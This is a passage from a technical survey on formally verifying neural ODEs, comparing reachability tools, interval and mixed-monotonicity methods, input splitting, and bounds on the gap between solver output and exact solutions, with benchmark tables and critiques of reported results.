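Flow* was the fastest tool on the linear spiral but timed out on every nonlinear model, including the shorter runs. On the cartpole, JuliaReach was more than 20 times as fast as NNVODE. It also computed smaller sets than NNVODE on every model except the linear spiral. The starting uncertainty in the cartpole runs was only 0.0001, so even the successful runs cover a very small set of starting states. (The comparison also included GoTube, whose enclosures hold only with a stated probability.)

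The failures of Flow* depend partly on its settings. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they are not experts in every tool and tried only three to five combinations of settings per benchmark. They ran Flow* with polynomials of degree up to 30, but JuliaReach with degree 5 in time and degree 1 in the starting state. A full polynomial of degree 20 in two state variables and time has 1,771 terms, while one of degree 5 has 56. An expert might have got results from Flow* with lower degrees or different time steps.

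The last set of experiments measured how computation time grows with network size. It used six networks with random weights, each containing two neural ODEs with tanh activations and between two and five state variables. The smallest network took between 3 and 57 seconds, depending on the size of the starting set. The two networks with five state variables took between 115 and 1,226 seconds. The number of state variables affected the time more than the number of inputs or outputs did. But the times did not rise steadily, and the longest run was not on the largest network.

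NNVODE was already slow with five state variables, while Kochdumper and Althoff could handle 48 in a handwritten model of gene regulation. One likely reason is that each variable's rate of change in such a model typically depends on only a few other variables, whereas in a fully connected network it depends on all of them.

### Why the digit classifiers were easier

The same paper verified handwritten-digit classifiers whose neural ODEs had up to 2,704 state dimensions, which was possible because those ODEs are linear. Over a fixed time, a linear ODE multiplies its starting state by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, as an ordinary linear layer does, so star sets can be propagated through it exactly. The method comes from work on "simulation-equivalent" reachability, which gives the set at each time step but not in between. This is enough for a classifier, which uses only the final state.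 The over-approximation in these proofs comes from the ReLU layers before the neural ODE.

For each model, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues took 50 random images and tried to prove that changing the pixels by up to a given amount could not change the label. The table shows the results when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2.

| Model | State dimensions of the ODE | Accuracy | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
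| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, small | 10 | 97.0% | 98% | 0.12 |
| Fully connected, medium | 16 | 97.7% | 98% | 0.21 |
| Fully connected, large | 16 | 97.6% | 96% | 0.50 |
| Convolutional, small | 676 | 97.1% | 86% | 17.6 |
| Convolutional, medium | 1,690 | 98.1% | 100% | 294 |
| Convolutional, large | 2,704 | 96.0% | 100% | 1,736 |

When only 80 pixels could change, but by up to 25.5 each, the share of images with a proof ranged from 78% for the small convolutional model to 100% for the two larger ones. An image without a proof may still be robust.

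These are guarantees, unlike the accuracies under attack that earlier papers reported, but they cover only small changes. A change of 2 is less than 1% of the pixel range and less than half the size of the attack that Yan and colleagues used on house numbers. We also learn little from these results about how hard it is to verify a classifier with a *nonlinear* neural ODE, because such a model would have hundreds of state variables, making it far larger than any nonlinear model in the paper.

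### Progress since 2022

Much of the later work on set propagation tests network controllers attached to known equations. This problem is easier in one respect, because the network usually acts only at fixed moments and a simpler formula governs the motion in between, but it is still hard. *POLAR-Express* (2023) compared several tools on such systems. On its most complicated example, NNV, the parent program of the 2022 tool, failed after one step, a combination of Flow* with a network verifier failed after three control steps, and JuliaReach's enclosure grew explosively after 25.

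*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses *hybrid zonotopes*, in which some coefficients can take only two values. This lets one set represent both branches of every ReLU exactly. The set's complexity grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs whose input can have either sign, so the method can replace the exact graphs of some of these ReLUs with enclosing triangles to keep the complexity within a chosen limit. The method applies to discrete-time recurrent networks, not to neural ODEs.

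Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, showed that Taylor polynomials, the usual replacement for tanh and similar functions, fail on wide sets. A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at one point. It converges only up to the distance from that point to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For inputs centred on 0, this distance is π/2 for tanh and π for the sigmoid. Beyond it, a higher degree makes the approximation worse. *Chebyshev polynomials* fit the function across the whole interval and have no such limit. The table gives the largest error for the sigmoid on inputs from −4 to 4.

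| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

The sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1, so even the Taylor error at degree 4 makes the enclosure nearly useless. In random tanh layers, the advantage of the Chebyshev enclosure over the Taylor one depended on the range of the neurons' inputs. The Taylor enclosure was only 2% wider with inputs up to 0.5 from the centre, but 46 times as wide with inputs up to 6 from it.

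The gains over many time steps were smaller. On an oscillator with a nonlinear damping term, the Taylor enclosure exploded at step 17 while the Chebyshev enclosure lasted all 100 steps, but Xie and Alanwar had chosen a starting set that was too wide for the Taylor method and not for the Chebyshev method. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed starting sets 7% to 22% wider than Taylor polynomials did on three families of handwritten equations, and up to 67% wider on a system with a network controller. They made no difference for polynomial equations, where neither method has to approximate anything.

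None of the benchmarks is a neural ODE. The method should work for one with tanh activations, since it covers any equation built from such functions, but nobody has shown how much it would help. Its proofs also cover only the output of a fixed-step solver. Extending them to the exact solution would require a bound on the solver's error at every step and another for the times between steps.

DiffReach, a tool that Shen and Chou released in May 2026, accepts neural ODEs. So does TNODEV, which relies on interval bounds and on splitting the starting set. DiffReach combines simple Taylor models with CROWN, a method that encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. Earlier combinations converted the Taylor model to a box before passing it to the network verifier, which lost the relationships between coordinates. DiffReach forces CROWN's two linear functions to have the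 same slope, so that together they form another Taylor model. It also limits the polynomials to a fixed number of terms, which makes the calculation fast on graphics processors.

In the largest test, six quadrotor drones with 72 state variables in total flew for two time units. DiffReach enclosed their reachable sets in 0.2 seconds, and in the position coordinates the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulations. However, Shen and Chou model quadrotors with handwritten equations, and use neural ODEs for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped object, where the contact forces are hard to write down. Penalizing large enclosures during training made them substantially tighter, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

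Long time spans remain difficult even for this method. For a quadrotor with a network controller, the enclosure's volume was typically 1.9 times that of the simulated set over the original time span and 18.6 times over a span five times as long. Those figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the enclosure became infinite.

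## Interval bounds and splitting the set of starting states

Boxes enclose a rotating set badly, but they take the least computation of any shape. A verifier can also keep using boxes and split the starting set into pieces small enough that the errors don't matter. Whether this works in practice depends on how quickly the verifier can compute each box and how many it needs.

### Two corners that bound every trajectory

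A box has a lower corner l and an upper corner u. *Mixed monotonicity* is a way of moving the two corners so that the box keeps containing every trajectory that started in it. It requires a *decomposition function* g(x, y), which takes two states and has three properties:

- g(x, x) = f(x).
- Component i of g never falls when a coordinate of x other than xᵢ rises.
- Component i of g never rises when any coordinate of y rises.

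The corners then follow l' = g(l, u) and u' = g(u, l), which together form one differential equation with twice as many variables as the original.

To see why no trajectory escapes, suppose one reaches the lower face of the box in coordinate i, so that xᵢ = lᵢ. Its velocity in that coordinate is gᵢ(x, x). Replacing the first x by l can't raise this value, because the other coordinates of l are no larger than those of x. Replacing the second x by u can't raise it either. The result, gᵢ(l, u), is the velocity of the face, so the trajectory moves upwards at least as fast as the face and can't cross it. Coogan's *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems* gives the full proof and shows how to include bounded disturbances, by giving the lower corner the disturbance that pushes it down most and the upper corner the one that pushes it up most.

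On the spiral, a larger x₂ raises x₁', so the first component of g takes x₂ from its first argument. A larger x₁ lowers x₂', so the second component takes x₁ from its second argument:

g(x, y) = (−0.1·x₁ + 2·x₂, −2·y₁ − 0.1·x₂)

The four equations for the corners are

l₁' = −0.1·l₁ + 2·l₂

l₂' = −2·u₁ − 0.1·l₂

u₁' = −0.1·u₁ + 2·u₂

u₂' = −2·l₁ − 0.1·u₂

Averaging the two corners gives the original spiral equation, so the centre of the box moves correctly. Subtracting them shows that the half-widths follow w₁' = −0.1w₁ + 2w₂ and w₂' = 2w₁ − 0.1w₂. If the box starts as the usual square, both half-widths are 0.1·e^(1.9t). This is the same growth as when a verifier re-encloses the set in a new box after every tiny step, so the method needs very little computation but doesn't avoid the wrapping effect.

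The method works much better for vector fields in which raising one coordinate never lowers the velocity of another. In that case we can take g(x, y) = f(x), both corners of the box follow real trajectories, and the box is the smallest that contains all the reachable states.

### Building g from bounds on the Jacobian

In a neural network, the effect of one coordinate on another can change sign from state to state. Suppose the derivative of fᵢ with respect to xⱼ ranges from −1 to 3. The usual construction keeps xⱼ in fᵢ and adds 1·(xⱼ − yⱼ). The sum's derivative with respect to xⱼ ranges from 0 to 4, its derivative with respect to yⱼ is −1, and the added term vanishes when x = y. If the range is mostly negative, the construction replaces xⱼ with yⱼ in fᵢ and adds a similar term.

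These added terms make the box grow faster, by an amount that depends on how tight the Jacobian bounds are. In an example from Coogan, x₁' = x₂² + 2. If x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the true velocity is between 2 and 2.25. Jacobian bounds that hold for x₂ between −5 and 5 give the two corners velocities of −7.75 and 12.25, while bounds that hold only between −0.5 and 0.5 give 1.25 and 3.25. Every system has a tightest possible g, but evaluating it means solving an optimisation problem at every moment. Even where a formula exists, its number of cases generally grows exponentially with the dimension.

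For a neural ODE, then, the verifier first needs a region that contains the whole reachable tube. It bounds the Jacobian over that region with interval arithmetic, builds g, and integrates the corners. It may seem circular to need a tube in order to compute a reachable set, but a rough tube will do, since it serves only to bound the Jacobian. (With tanh activations one could even skip it and use the fact that every slope lies between 0 and 1, at the cost of a wider box.)

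### Splitting on the spiral

The toy classifier returns "left" if x₁ is negative at t = 1, and we want to verify that it does so for every starting point in the square. Without splitting, the final box is centred at x₁ = −0.377, but its half-width has grown to 0.669. It therefore includes values up to 0.292 and cannot prove that the answer is always "left". The smallest box around the true reachable set has a half-width of only 0.120.

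The verifier cuts the square in two but can't decide either half. It then cuts each half the other way, and three of the four quarters pass. The check fails on the fourth, centred at (0.95, 0.05), by 0.018, but both halves of that quarter pass. In total, the verifier computes nine boxes and proves the property on five pieces. The logarithmic norm gave the same proof from one trajectory, but it relied on the spiral contracting in the ordinary distance. Splitting works for any Lipschitz field because the boxes shrink towards points as the pieces shrink, so enough splitting proves the property for any system that satisfies it with a positive margin.

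*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) already combines an embedding of this kind with splitting for systems with neural network controllers, using CROWN to bound the controller's output.

### Following only the boundary

Liang and colleagues compute enclosures only for the faces of the starting box, because a flow map sends boundaries to boundaries. They can use any existing reachability tool for this. If the image of the boundary stays inside a safe region that has no holes, so does the image of the interior.

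Checking only the boundary of the reachable set can miss unsafe states that lie in a hole in the safe set. Suppose the unsafe states are a disc of radius 0.01 around the point that the spiral reaches from (1, 0) at t = 1. The boundary of the reachable set stays about 0.09 away from that point, so a check of the boundary alone would find nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. This rules out holes in the plane, but in three dimensions a thick hollow shell is simply connected despite the hole in its middle. The condition should be that the safe set surrounds no unsafe states. Boxes and other convex safe sets, which people mostly use, meet this condition.

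A face is thinner than the whole set, so its enclosure grows less. For the toy classifier, three of the square's four edges pass without being split and the top edge passes after one split, so the check takes six boxes instead of nine.

Liang and colleagues report a larger saving on a nonlinear spiral over 6 time units, using CORA's zonotopes. They split the starting set more and more finely until the proof succeeded. The boundary method took 16 pieces and 516 seconds, including the failed rounds, while splitting the whole square took 49 cells and 1,856 seconds. On the 12-dimensional cartpole, over 1.1 time units, CORA could not prove safety from the whole starting box in one piece. The boundary method succeeded without further cuts in about 7,400 seconds, or roughly five minutes per face. The safe set restricted only two of the twelve coordinates.

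The saving is smaller in high dimensions. An n-dimensional box has 2n faces, each a box of dimension n − 1. If every side is divided into k pieces, the whole set has kⁿ cells and the boundary has 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ pieces, so the boundary has fewer pieces only if k is greater than 2n. In the plane that means more than four pieces per side, and in Liang and colleagues' timings the boundary method was slower per round until each side had four pieces. In 12 dimensions, halving every side gives 4,096 cells but 49,152 pieces of boundary. The method still helps there if the faces need no cutting, as with the cartpole.

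### What the first interval study found

*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) tested the interval method on neural ODEs using TIRA, a toolbox for interval reachability. It compared the method with CORA and NNV 2.0, which now includes NNVODE's methods. The models were the nonlinear spiral, run for one time unit, and the five-dimensional fixed-point attractor, run for two. In the table, a lower tightness score means a smaller enclosure, and the attractor's score is for its first two coordinates.

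| Method | Spiral, score | Spiral, seconds | Attractor, score | Attractor, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA, whole set | 1.61 | 19.6 | 1.33 | 13.2 |
| CORA, boundary | 1.15 | 70.8 | 1.18 | 109.1 |
| NNV 2.0 | 1.71 | 17.3 | 2.52 | 12.0 |
| Intervals, one step | 24.59 | 0.66 | 2.29 | 0.83 |
| Intervals, many steps | 24.59 | 63.1 | 2.29 | 25.4 |
| Intervals, boundary | 12.05 | 2.84 | 2.29 | 7.06 |

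Intervals worked poorly on the spiral, which rotates, and reasonably well on the attractor. Dividing the time span into many steps took up to 96 times as long without improving the result. This is expected because the corners follow an ordinary differential equation, and stopping and restarting the integration gives the same result unless each step uses its own, tighter Jacobian bounds.

Following the boundary halved the spiral's score but didn't change the attractor's. This is because each of the first two coordinates in the attractor's equations affects only itself, so fixing one of them on a face leaves the other widths unchanged.

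The poster on the interval method reports that it is 131 times faster than CORA on the attractor, but that figure is for CORA's slow boundary run. The method is about 16 times faster than CORA's ordinary run.

### TNODEV's loop

In June 2026 the same three researchers released TNODEV, which puts the interval method inside a complete verifier. According to Sayed and colleagues, earlier tools for neural ODEs computed one enclosure per question and stopped. TNODEV first simulates a sample of starting states and stops if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it puts the whole starting set in a queue as its first cell. It then repeatedly takes a cell from the queue, computes its box, and checks whether the box is safe. If not, it cuts the cell in half along one dimension and returns both halves to the queue. An empty queue proves safety. If TNODEV reaches a limit on iterations or time first, it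 returns "unknown". Cells don't depend on one another, so several processors can check them at once.

The choice of dimension matters a great deal, and the paper tests three rules:

- The naive rule cuts the longest side.
- The Jacobian-guided rule multiplies each side's length by the largest effect, in absolute value, that its coordinate can have on any velocity, and cuts the side with the highest product.
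- The gradient rule shifts the cell slightly along each dimension, recomputes the box each time, and cuts where the box's total width changed most. This takes n extra boxes per cut.

The table gives the number of iterations and the total time for each rule. The limits were 5,000 iterations and two hours.

| Model | Dimensions | Naive | Jacobian-guided | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear spiral | 2 | 31 (6.8 s) | 29 (6.5 s) | Unknown |
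| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 5 (15.6 s) | 3 (10.8 s) | 11 (47.0 s) |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 17 (53.8 s) | 9 (34.5 s) | 3 (53.8 s) |
| Cartpole | 12 | 2,037 (2.7 min) | 63 (56 s) | Unknown |
| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 15 (4.8 min) | 7 (2.7 min) | Unknown |
| Cruise control, tanh | 8 | 41 (20.0 min) | 37 (29.6 min) | Unknown |

On the cartpole, the starting box is equally wide in all 12 dimensions, so the naive rule has no basis for choosing among them. It ended with 1,019 safe cells, close to the 1,024 produced by halving ten sides once each. The Jacobian-guided rule needed only 32 because it mainly split the sides that mattered. Its running time was 56 seconds, compared with 164 for the naive rule, a proportionally much smaller reduction than in the number of iterations. The gradient rule didn't certify any cells in 5,000 iterations.

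The gradient rule's failure on the linear spiral is more surprising because that model has only two dimensions. Sayed and colleagues suggest that local estimates can lead to poor sequences of cuts. The reason is probably simpler. For a linear equation, the width of the final box depends on the size of the starting cell but not on its position, so shifting the cell doesn't change the width, and the rule's cuts are based only on numerical noise.

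In the cruise-control model, a network controller acts every 0.1 seconds on a learned model of two cars. The car in front brakes at 2 m/s², and the goal is to prove that, for five seconds, the car behind keeps a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. The benchmark's original starting set could be verified as a single box, so Sayed and colleagues widened the range of starting speeds to make splitting necessary. With the tanh model, the Jacobian-guided rule needed slightly fewer iterations than the naive rule but took almost ten minutes longer.

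They also chose the safe sets for both spirals themselves, so these experiments show that the loop works but are weaker evidence of how well it would handle requirements from elsewhere. Apart from the cruise-control requirement, the properties concern only the final state, not the path to it.

### How much faster is it?

Sayed and colleagues also timed how long each tool took to compute a single enclosure. Width here means the side of a cube with the same volume as the enclosure.

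| Tool | Spiral, width | Spiral, seconds | Attractor, width | Attractor, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TNODEV | 2.031 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 4.20 | 0.040 | 2.16 |
| CORA | 0.467 | 24.99 | 0.022 | 12.34 |

TNODEV was 14 times as fast as NNV 2.0 on the nonlinear spiral and 83 times as fast as CORA, but its enclosure was about four times as wide. On the attractor it was 7 and 39 times as fast, with an enclosure narrower than NNV 2.0's. (NNV 2.0's widths are slightly unfavourable to it, because they measure a box around its star set, while CORA's measure the zonotope itself.)

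These ratios probably overstate the advantage. TNODEV obtains the tube for its Jacobian bounds from CORA, the tool it beats by a factor of 83. Sayed and colleagues include bounding the Jacobian, constructing g and integrating the corners in the work of one call, but not computing the tube. On the nonlinear spiral and the attractor, the full loop with either of the first two rules took three to four seconds per iteration, ten times as long as the reported call, so most of the time was spent outside the call, possibly on computing the tube.

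A single tube could be reused for every cell in the loop, because a tube for the full starting set also contains the trajectories from each cell. The tube would need to be computed only once, but the Jacobian bounds would stay equally loose however small the cells became.

The time spans are also short or unstated. The cruise-control runs cover five seconds, and the paper gives no final time for the other dynamical models. The 2025 study covered one time unit for the spiral and two for the attractor, whereas Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran both for ten. This is a large difference because boxes can grow exponentially with time.

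TNODEV's proof also has a gap, because the tool integrates the corners with an ordinary numerical solver and the paper doesn't bound the solver's error. The theorem guarantees that the *exact* corners enclose every trajectory, but the computed corners may lie slightly inside them. On the spiral, ten Euler steps of 0.1 multiply the half-width by 5.69 instead of 6.69, which makes the box 15% too narrow. It still contains the true set, because the exact box was far too wide. A field whose exact box is tight would have no such slack. A good solver makes a much smaller error than Euler's method, and a wrong verdict seems unlikely unless the margin is tiny. But without an error bound, TNODEV's results for nonlinear models aren't quite sound in the strict sense. Adding a bound should take little computation, since it has to cover the error of only one trajectory per cell.

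### Digit classifiers

The last experiments use two of the convolutional digit classifiers from NNVODE's original study. Each pixel may change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, a quarter of the change allowed in the earlier table.

| Classifier | Tool | Proved robust, of 50 | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small (676 dimensions) | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.8 |
| Small (676 dimensions) | TNODEV | 29 | 2.2 |
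| Medium (1,690 dimensions) | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 |
| Medium (1,690 dimensions) | TNODEV | 30 | 0.83 |

TNODEV was 200 times as fast as NNV 2.0 on the medium classifier but certified 20 fewer images on each classifier. When the permitted change was doubled from 0.5 to 1, TNODEV certified only one of 50 images on each classifier, while NNV 2.0 still certified 49 on one and 50 on the other.

For the results in the table, Sayed and colleagues used the exact flow of the classifiers' linear equations, which multiplies the state by a matrix M and adds a constant. To find each upper limit of the smallest box around the result, multiply the positive entries of M by the upper limits of the inputs and the negative entries by the lower limits. NNV 2.0 handled all the other layers. These results used neither splitting nor mixed monotonicity. When Sayed and colleagues tried mixed monotonicity on the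 full-image problem, it certified no images. It succeeded only when a single pixel could change, and took about 26 minutes per image.

Even the smallest box loses too much information. The box's total width grew about sevenfold across the small classifier's differential equation and eightfold across the medium one's. A box also discards the relationships between coordinates. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, their difference barely changes, but a box allows one to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest. The classifier's final layer compares weighted sums of the coordinates, so it depends on these relationships, which star sets keep.

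To check whether some of the loss occurred earlier, Sayed and colleagues also computed the tightest possible limits on the states entering the equation. This took 23 and 36 seconds per image and certified no additional images.

### Why splitting scales badly

Splitting, like covering the starting set with simulations, needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with both the dimension and the time span. On a linear field, halving every side of a cell only halves the width of the final box, so a proof that needs boxes ten times as narrow in every direction needs 100 times as many cells in two dimensions and 10¹² times as many in twelve.

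If boxes grow as they do on the spiral, each extra time unit requires about 45 times as many cells in two dimensions, and about 8 billion times as many in 12 dimensions with the same growth rate. Processing cells in parallel divides the running time by the number of processors, which does little to offset this growth.

A property often depends on only a few directions, which can reduce the number of cells needed and is presumably why 32 were enough for the cartpole. Its starting box was also tiny, extending only 0.0001 from the centre in each direction, a tenth as far as in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Splitting is less promising for images, because halving the range of each of an image's 784 pixels once would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Sayed and colleagues leave the splitting of image inputs to future work.

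## The equation and the solver that computes it

Most of the reachability tools described so far prove properties of the learned equation's exact solution, but a deployed neural ODE returns what its solver computes. The difference is usually small, though in some trained models it is so large that the equation no longer describes what the model does.

### Local and global error

A *fixed-step* solver divides the time span into equal steps. Its *local error* is the error it makes in one step from a correct state. Its *global error* is the total error at the end, after later steps have enlarged or reduced the earlier errors. For Euler's method with step h, the local error is about ½h² times the acceleration. Halving the step divides the local error by four but doubles the number of steps, so the global error only halves.

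On the spiral, ten Euler steps of 0.1 from (1, 0) reach t = 1 with a global error of 0.20. A hundred steps of 0.01 reduce the error to 0.018. Better formulas reduce it far more than shorter steps do. The *midpoint method* takes half an Euler step, then uses the velocity at that point for the whole step. The classical fourth-order *Runge–Kutta method* combines four velocities per step, and its error with ten steps of 0.1 is about 0.00002. Euler's method with 40 steps evaluates the vector field the same 40 times and has an error of 0.047.

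*DiffEqFlux.jl* (2019), which presents a software library for neural differential equations, notes that modern solvers combine such formulas with *adaptive* steps. An adaptive solver computes each step with two methods of different order and estimates the error from the difference between the results. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Otherwise it accepts the step and uses the estimate to choose the next step size.

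The sequence of steps therefore depends on the input. Suppose a solver on the spiral compares Euler's method with the midpoint method. At distance r from the origin, the two results differ by 2.005·h²·r for a step of length h. With a tolerance of 0.01, the longest acceptable first step is 0.071 from (1, 0), but over the usual starting square it takes every value from 0.067 to 0.074. A verifier that follows the solver must thus account for infinitely many step sequences, beginning with the first step.

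The solver's output may not be a continuous function of the input. When a practical solver rejects a step, it usually shortens the step by an extra safety factor. A tiny change in the input can therefore turn an accepted step into a clearly shorter one and make the output jump. The boundary method of Liang and colleagues requires a continuous, invertible flow map, so it doesn't apply to a solver whose output jumps this way.

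### When the solver becomes part of the model

In the earlier swap example, one Euler step of size 1 on x' = −2x exchanges 1 and −1. If a model trained with that step learns this equation, a classifier that reads the sign of the final state gets both inputs right. With two steps of 0.5, both inputs end at 0. With three or more steps, or with the exact solution, each input keeps its sign, so the classifier gets both wrong even though the equation is solved more accurately.

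*ResNet After All?* (Ott, Katiyar and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary training can produce such models. The experiments described here come from its first version, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020). They used four classification tasks: points on three concentric spheres, a particle that rolls with friction into one of three valleys, handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs. Ott and colleagues trained models with Euler's method or the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method at various fixed step sizes, then tested them with other step sizes and more accurate solvers.

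On the particle task, training with steps of 1/256 gave smooth trajectories that didn't cross, while steps of 1/8 gave trajectories that did. Accuracy did not clearly depend on step size when training and testing used the same solver, so the usual results would not reveal the problem. But the accuracy of models trained with the larger steps dropped sharply when they were run with a more accurate solver.

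Each task had a critical step size below which a better solver made no difference. Euler's method needed between 9 and 16 network evaluations to reach it for digits, 17 to 33 for CIFAR-10, 33 to 65 for the particle and 65 to 129 for the spheres. The Runge–Kutta method allowed longer steps. Adaptive solvers showed the same transition, with error tolerance in place of step size.

Above the critical step size, training produces a discrete program made up of the weights and one particular solver. Its trajectories can cross, and a proof about the equation's exact solution may not apply to the program.

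Ott and colleagues suggest adjusting the step size during training. Every 50 training iterations, their algorithm compares the model's accuracy on a batch of data using the training solver and using a better solver. If accuracy is much lower with the better solver, the algorithm shortens the step. Otherwise, it cautiously lengthens it. Final accuracy was within one percentage point of the best solver-independent model from a grid search on three of the tasks, and 2.5 points lower on the particle task.

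This check is sensible but insufficient for verification. Two solvers can agree on every label in a batch even if their final states differ, because the classifier's last layer can map slightly different states to the same label. The check gives no bound for inputs outside the batch.

### Bounding the gap

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, derive such a bound. They compare a neural ODE over one time unit with a residual network of N layers, each of which is an Euler step of size 1/N. Let L be the field's Lipschitz constant and C a bound on the acceleration along the exact trajectory. Each step adds an error of at most C/(2N²) and multiplies the existing error by at most 1 + L/N. Adding up all N steps gives a global error of at most

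C/(2N) · ((1 + L/N)^N − 1)/L ≤ C/(2N) · (e^L − 1)/L.

For ten steps on the spiral from (1, 0), the bound is 0.64, about three times the actual error. The bound is exact when the velocity depends only on time and changes at a constant rate.

If a network's layers have different weights, C can grow with the number of layers, and the bound might not shrink. In one of Sander and colleagues' examples, the weight θ alternates between 1 and −1 and each layer adds θ²/N to the state, so the N layers together add 1. In the matching differential equation, θ has to move smoothly between 1 and −1, passing through 0, so the equation adds only 1/3. The gap of 2/3 stays the same however deep the network is.

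Sander and colleagues prove that a network with linear layers approaches a neural ODE at a rate of 1/N, where N is the number of layers, if neighbouring layers start with similar weights and the initial loss is small enough. Under these conditions, training keeps the weights of neighbouring layers similar.

### Using one model to verify the other

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, use an error bound to transfer safety proofs between a neural ODE and a residual network with a single block. From an input u, the network computes u + f(u). By Taylor's theorem, the exact solution of the neural ODE at time 1 is

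u + f(u) + ½·f′(x)·f(x),

where f′ is the Jacobian and x is some unknown state on the trajectory. (Each coordinate may need a different x, so the verifier has to enclose the errors in a box or another convex set. Sayed and colleagues use a box.)

The method first encloses the reachable tube of the neural ODE from time 0 to 1. It then bounds ½·f′(x)·f(x) over the tube, which gives a set E that contains every possible error. To verify the neural ODE, it encloses the outputs of the residual network, adds E, and checks whether the result lies inside the safe set. To verify the residual network, it encloses the final states of the neural ODE, adds the negatives of the errors in E, and makes the same check. In either case, the result is inconclusive if the enlarged set is not entirely inside the safe set.

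Sayed and colleagues present this as a way to verify one model without running a verification tool on it, but that is true only for the residual network. Verifying the neural ODE with this method requires the ODE's reachable tube, and computing the tube normally also gives the final reachable set, which the user could check directly. The method looks more useful for someone who has both models and wants one analysis to cover them.

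The example is the five-dimensional fixed-point attractor from the earlier benchmarks. Each starting coordinate varies by roughly 0.05 to 0.16. The first coordinate must end between 0.2 and 0.6, and the second between 0.3 and 0.85. CORA computed the tube and the errors, which were at most 0.064 in every coordinate. The method proved each model safe using the other's reachable set. The proof needed the error set because some simulated outputs of the neural ODE fell outside the enclosure of the residual network's outputs.

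One Euler step works for the attractor, whose dynamics are gentle, but not for the spiral. Starting from (1, 0), a single step of size 1 gives (0.9, −2), while the exact solution is (−0.377, −0.823). Used as toy classifiers, the residual network, which takes the single Euler step, outputs "right" and the neural ODE outputs "left". Any set that contains the error between the two models is therefore too large to prove much.

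Sayed and colleagues also compared their error set with the bound of Sander and colleagues. With L = 3.62, the factor (e^L − 1)/L is about 10, so the older bound allows an error of up to 0.64 in each of the five coordinates. The resulting five-dimensional cube has about 16 million times the volume of the new error set and extends well past the safe set, so it cannot be used to prove safety. Sayed (2026) repeats the figure of 16 million in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* without mentioning that it is a ratio of five-dimensional volumes.

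The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the older bound. The factor of 10 accounts for errors that grow during later steps, but here there is only one step. Setting N = 1 in the left-hand expression above makes the factor exactly 1, which removes a factor of 100,000 from the volume ratio. The remaining factor of about 160 is a real advantage that comes from using a box with a different range for each coordinate instead of a cube centred on zero.

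### GAINS: following every path the solver can take

In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023), Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues verify the solver's output directly, including the effect of adaptive steps. They were motivated partly by a dispute over whether adaptive steps only hide gradients from attackers. A proof avoids this dispute because it covers every perturbation. Their framework, GAINS, combines a restricted solver, a graph of its possible paths and a way to propagate linear bounds through that graph.

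The restricted solver can only double its step size, keep it or halve it. Let δ be the estimated error divided by the tolerance, and p the order of the solver. If δ is at most 2^(−p), the error should still be acceptable after doubling, so the solver accepts the step and doubles the next one. If δ is greater than 1, it rejects the step and tries again with half the size. In between, it accepts the step and keeps the size. The first step size is fixed at an average computed during training. A given time and step size can therefore lead to only three successors, and two rounds can lead to at most nine.

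This solver takes at most twice as many steps as an ordinary adaptive solver, if the ordinary one never changes its step size by more than a factor of two at once. In Zeqiri and colleagues' tests, switching between the two solvers changed accuracy by no more than the variation between training runs.

The number of paths is now finite, but three choices at each of 20 steps still allow 3.5 billion of them. Many paths reach the same time with the same step size, so GAINS merges them. It builds a graph in which each node represents a time t and a step size h, and stores a box that contains every state the solver could have there.

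Suppose the final time is 1 and the first step size is 1/2. GAINS pushes the whole set of inputs through one solver step and computes bounds on δ. If the bounds rule out doubling the step size but leave open whether the solver accepts the step, GAINS adds the node (1/2, 1/2) for acceptance and (0, 1/4) for rejection. It continues from (0, 1/4), the node with the earliest time. If δ is certainly below 1 there but may or may not be small enough for doubling, GAINS adds (1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2). When a second path reaches an existing node, GAINS enlarges that node's box to cover the new states. It stops when every path has reached the final time.

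The size of the graph is easy to bound. If the solver has a smallest step h_min and runs until time T, each step size can occur at no more than T/h_min different times, and there are about log₂(T/h_min) step sizes. With T = 1 and the paper's smallest step of 0.02, that is about 300 nodes. The number of nodes grows like T·log T, and since there is at most one edge between any two nodes, the number of edges grows at most like T²·log²T. (This is a generous bound, because no node has more than three successors.)

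Boxes alone are often too loose, so GAINS also uses *linear bounds*, as CROWN does. For each neuron, it finds two linear functions of the previous layer that bound the neuron's value from below and above. Substituting these backwards through each layer and solver step gives bounds on the output as linear functions of the input. At each neuron, GAINS uses the tighter of the box and linear bounds.

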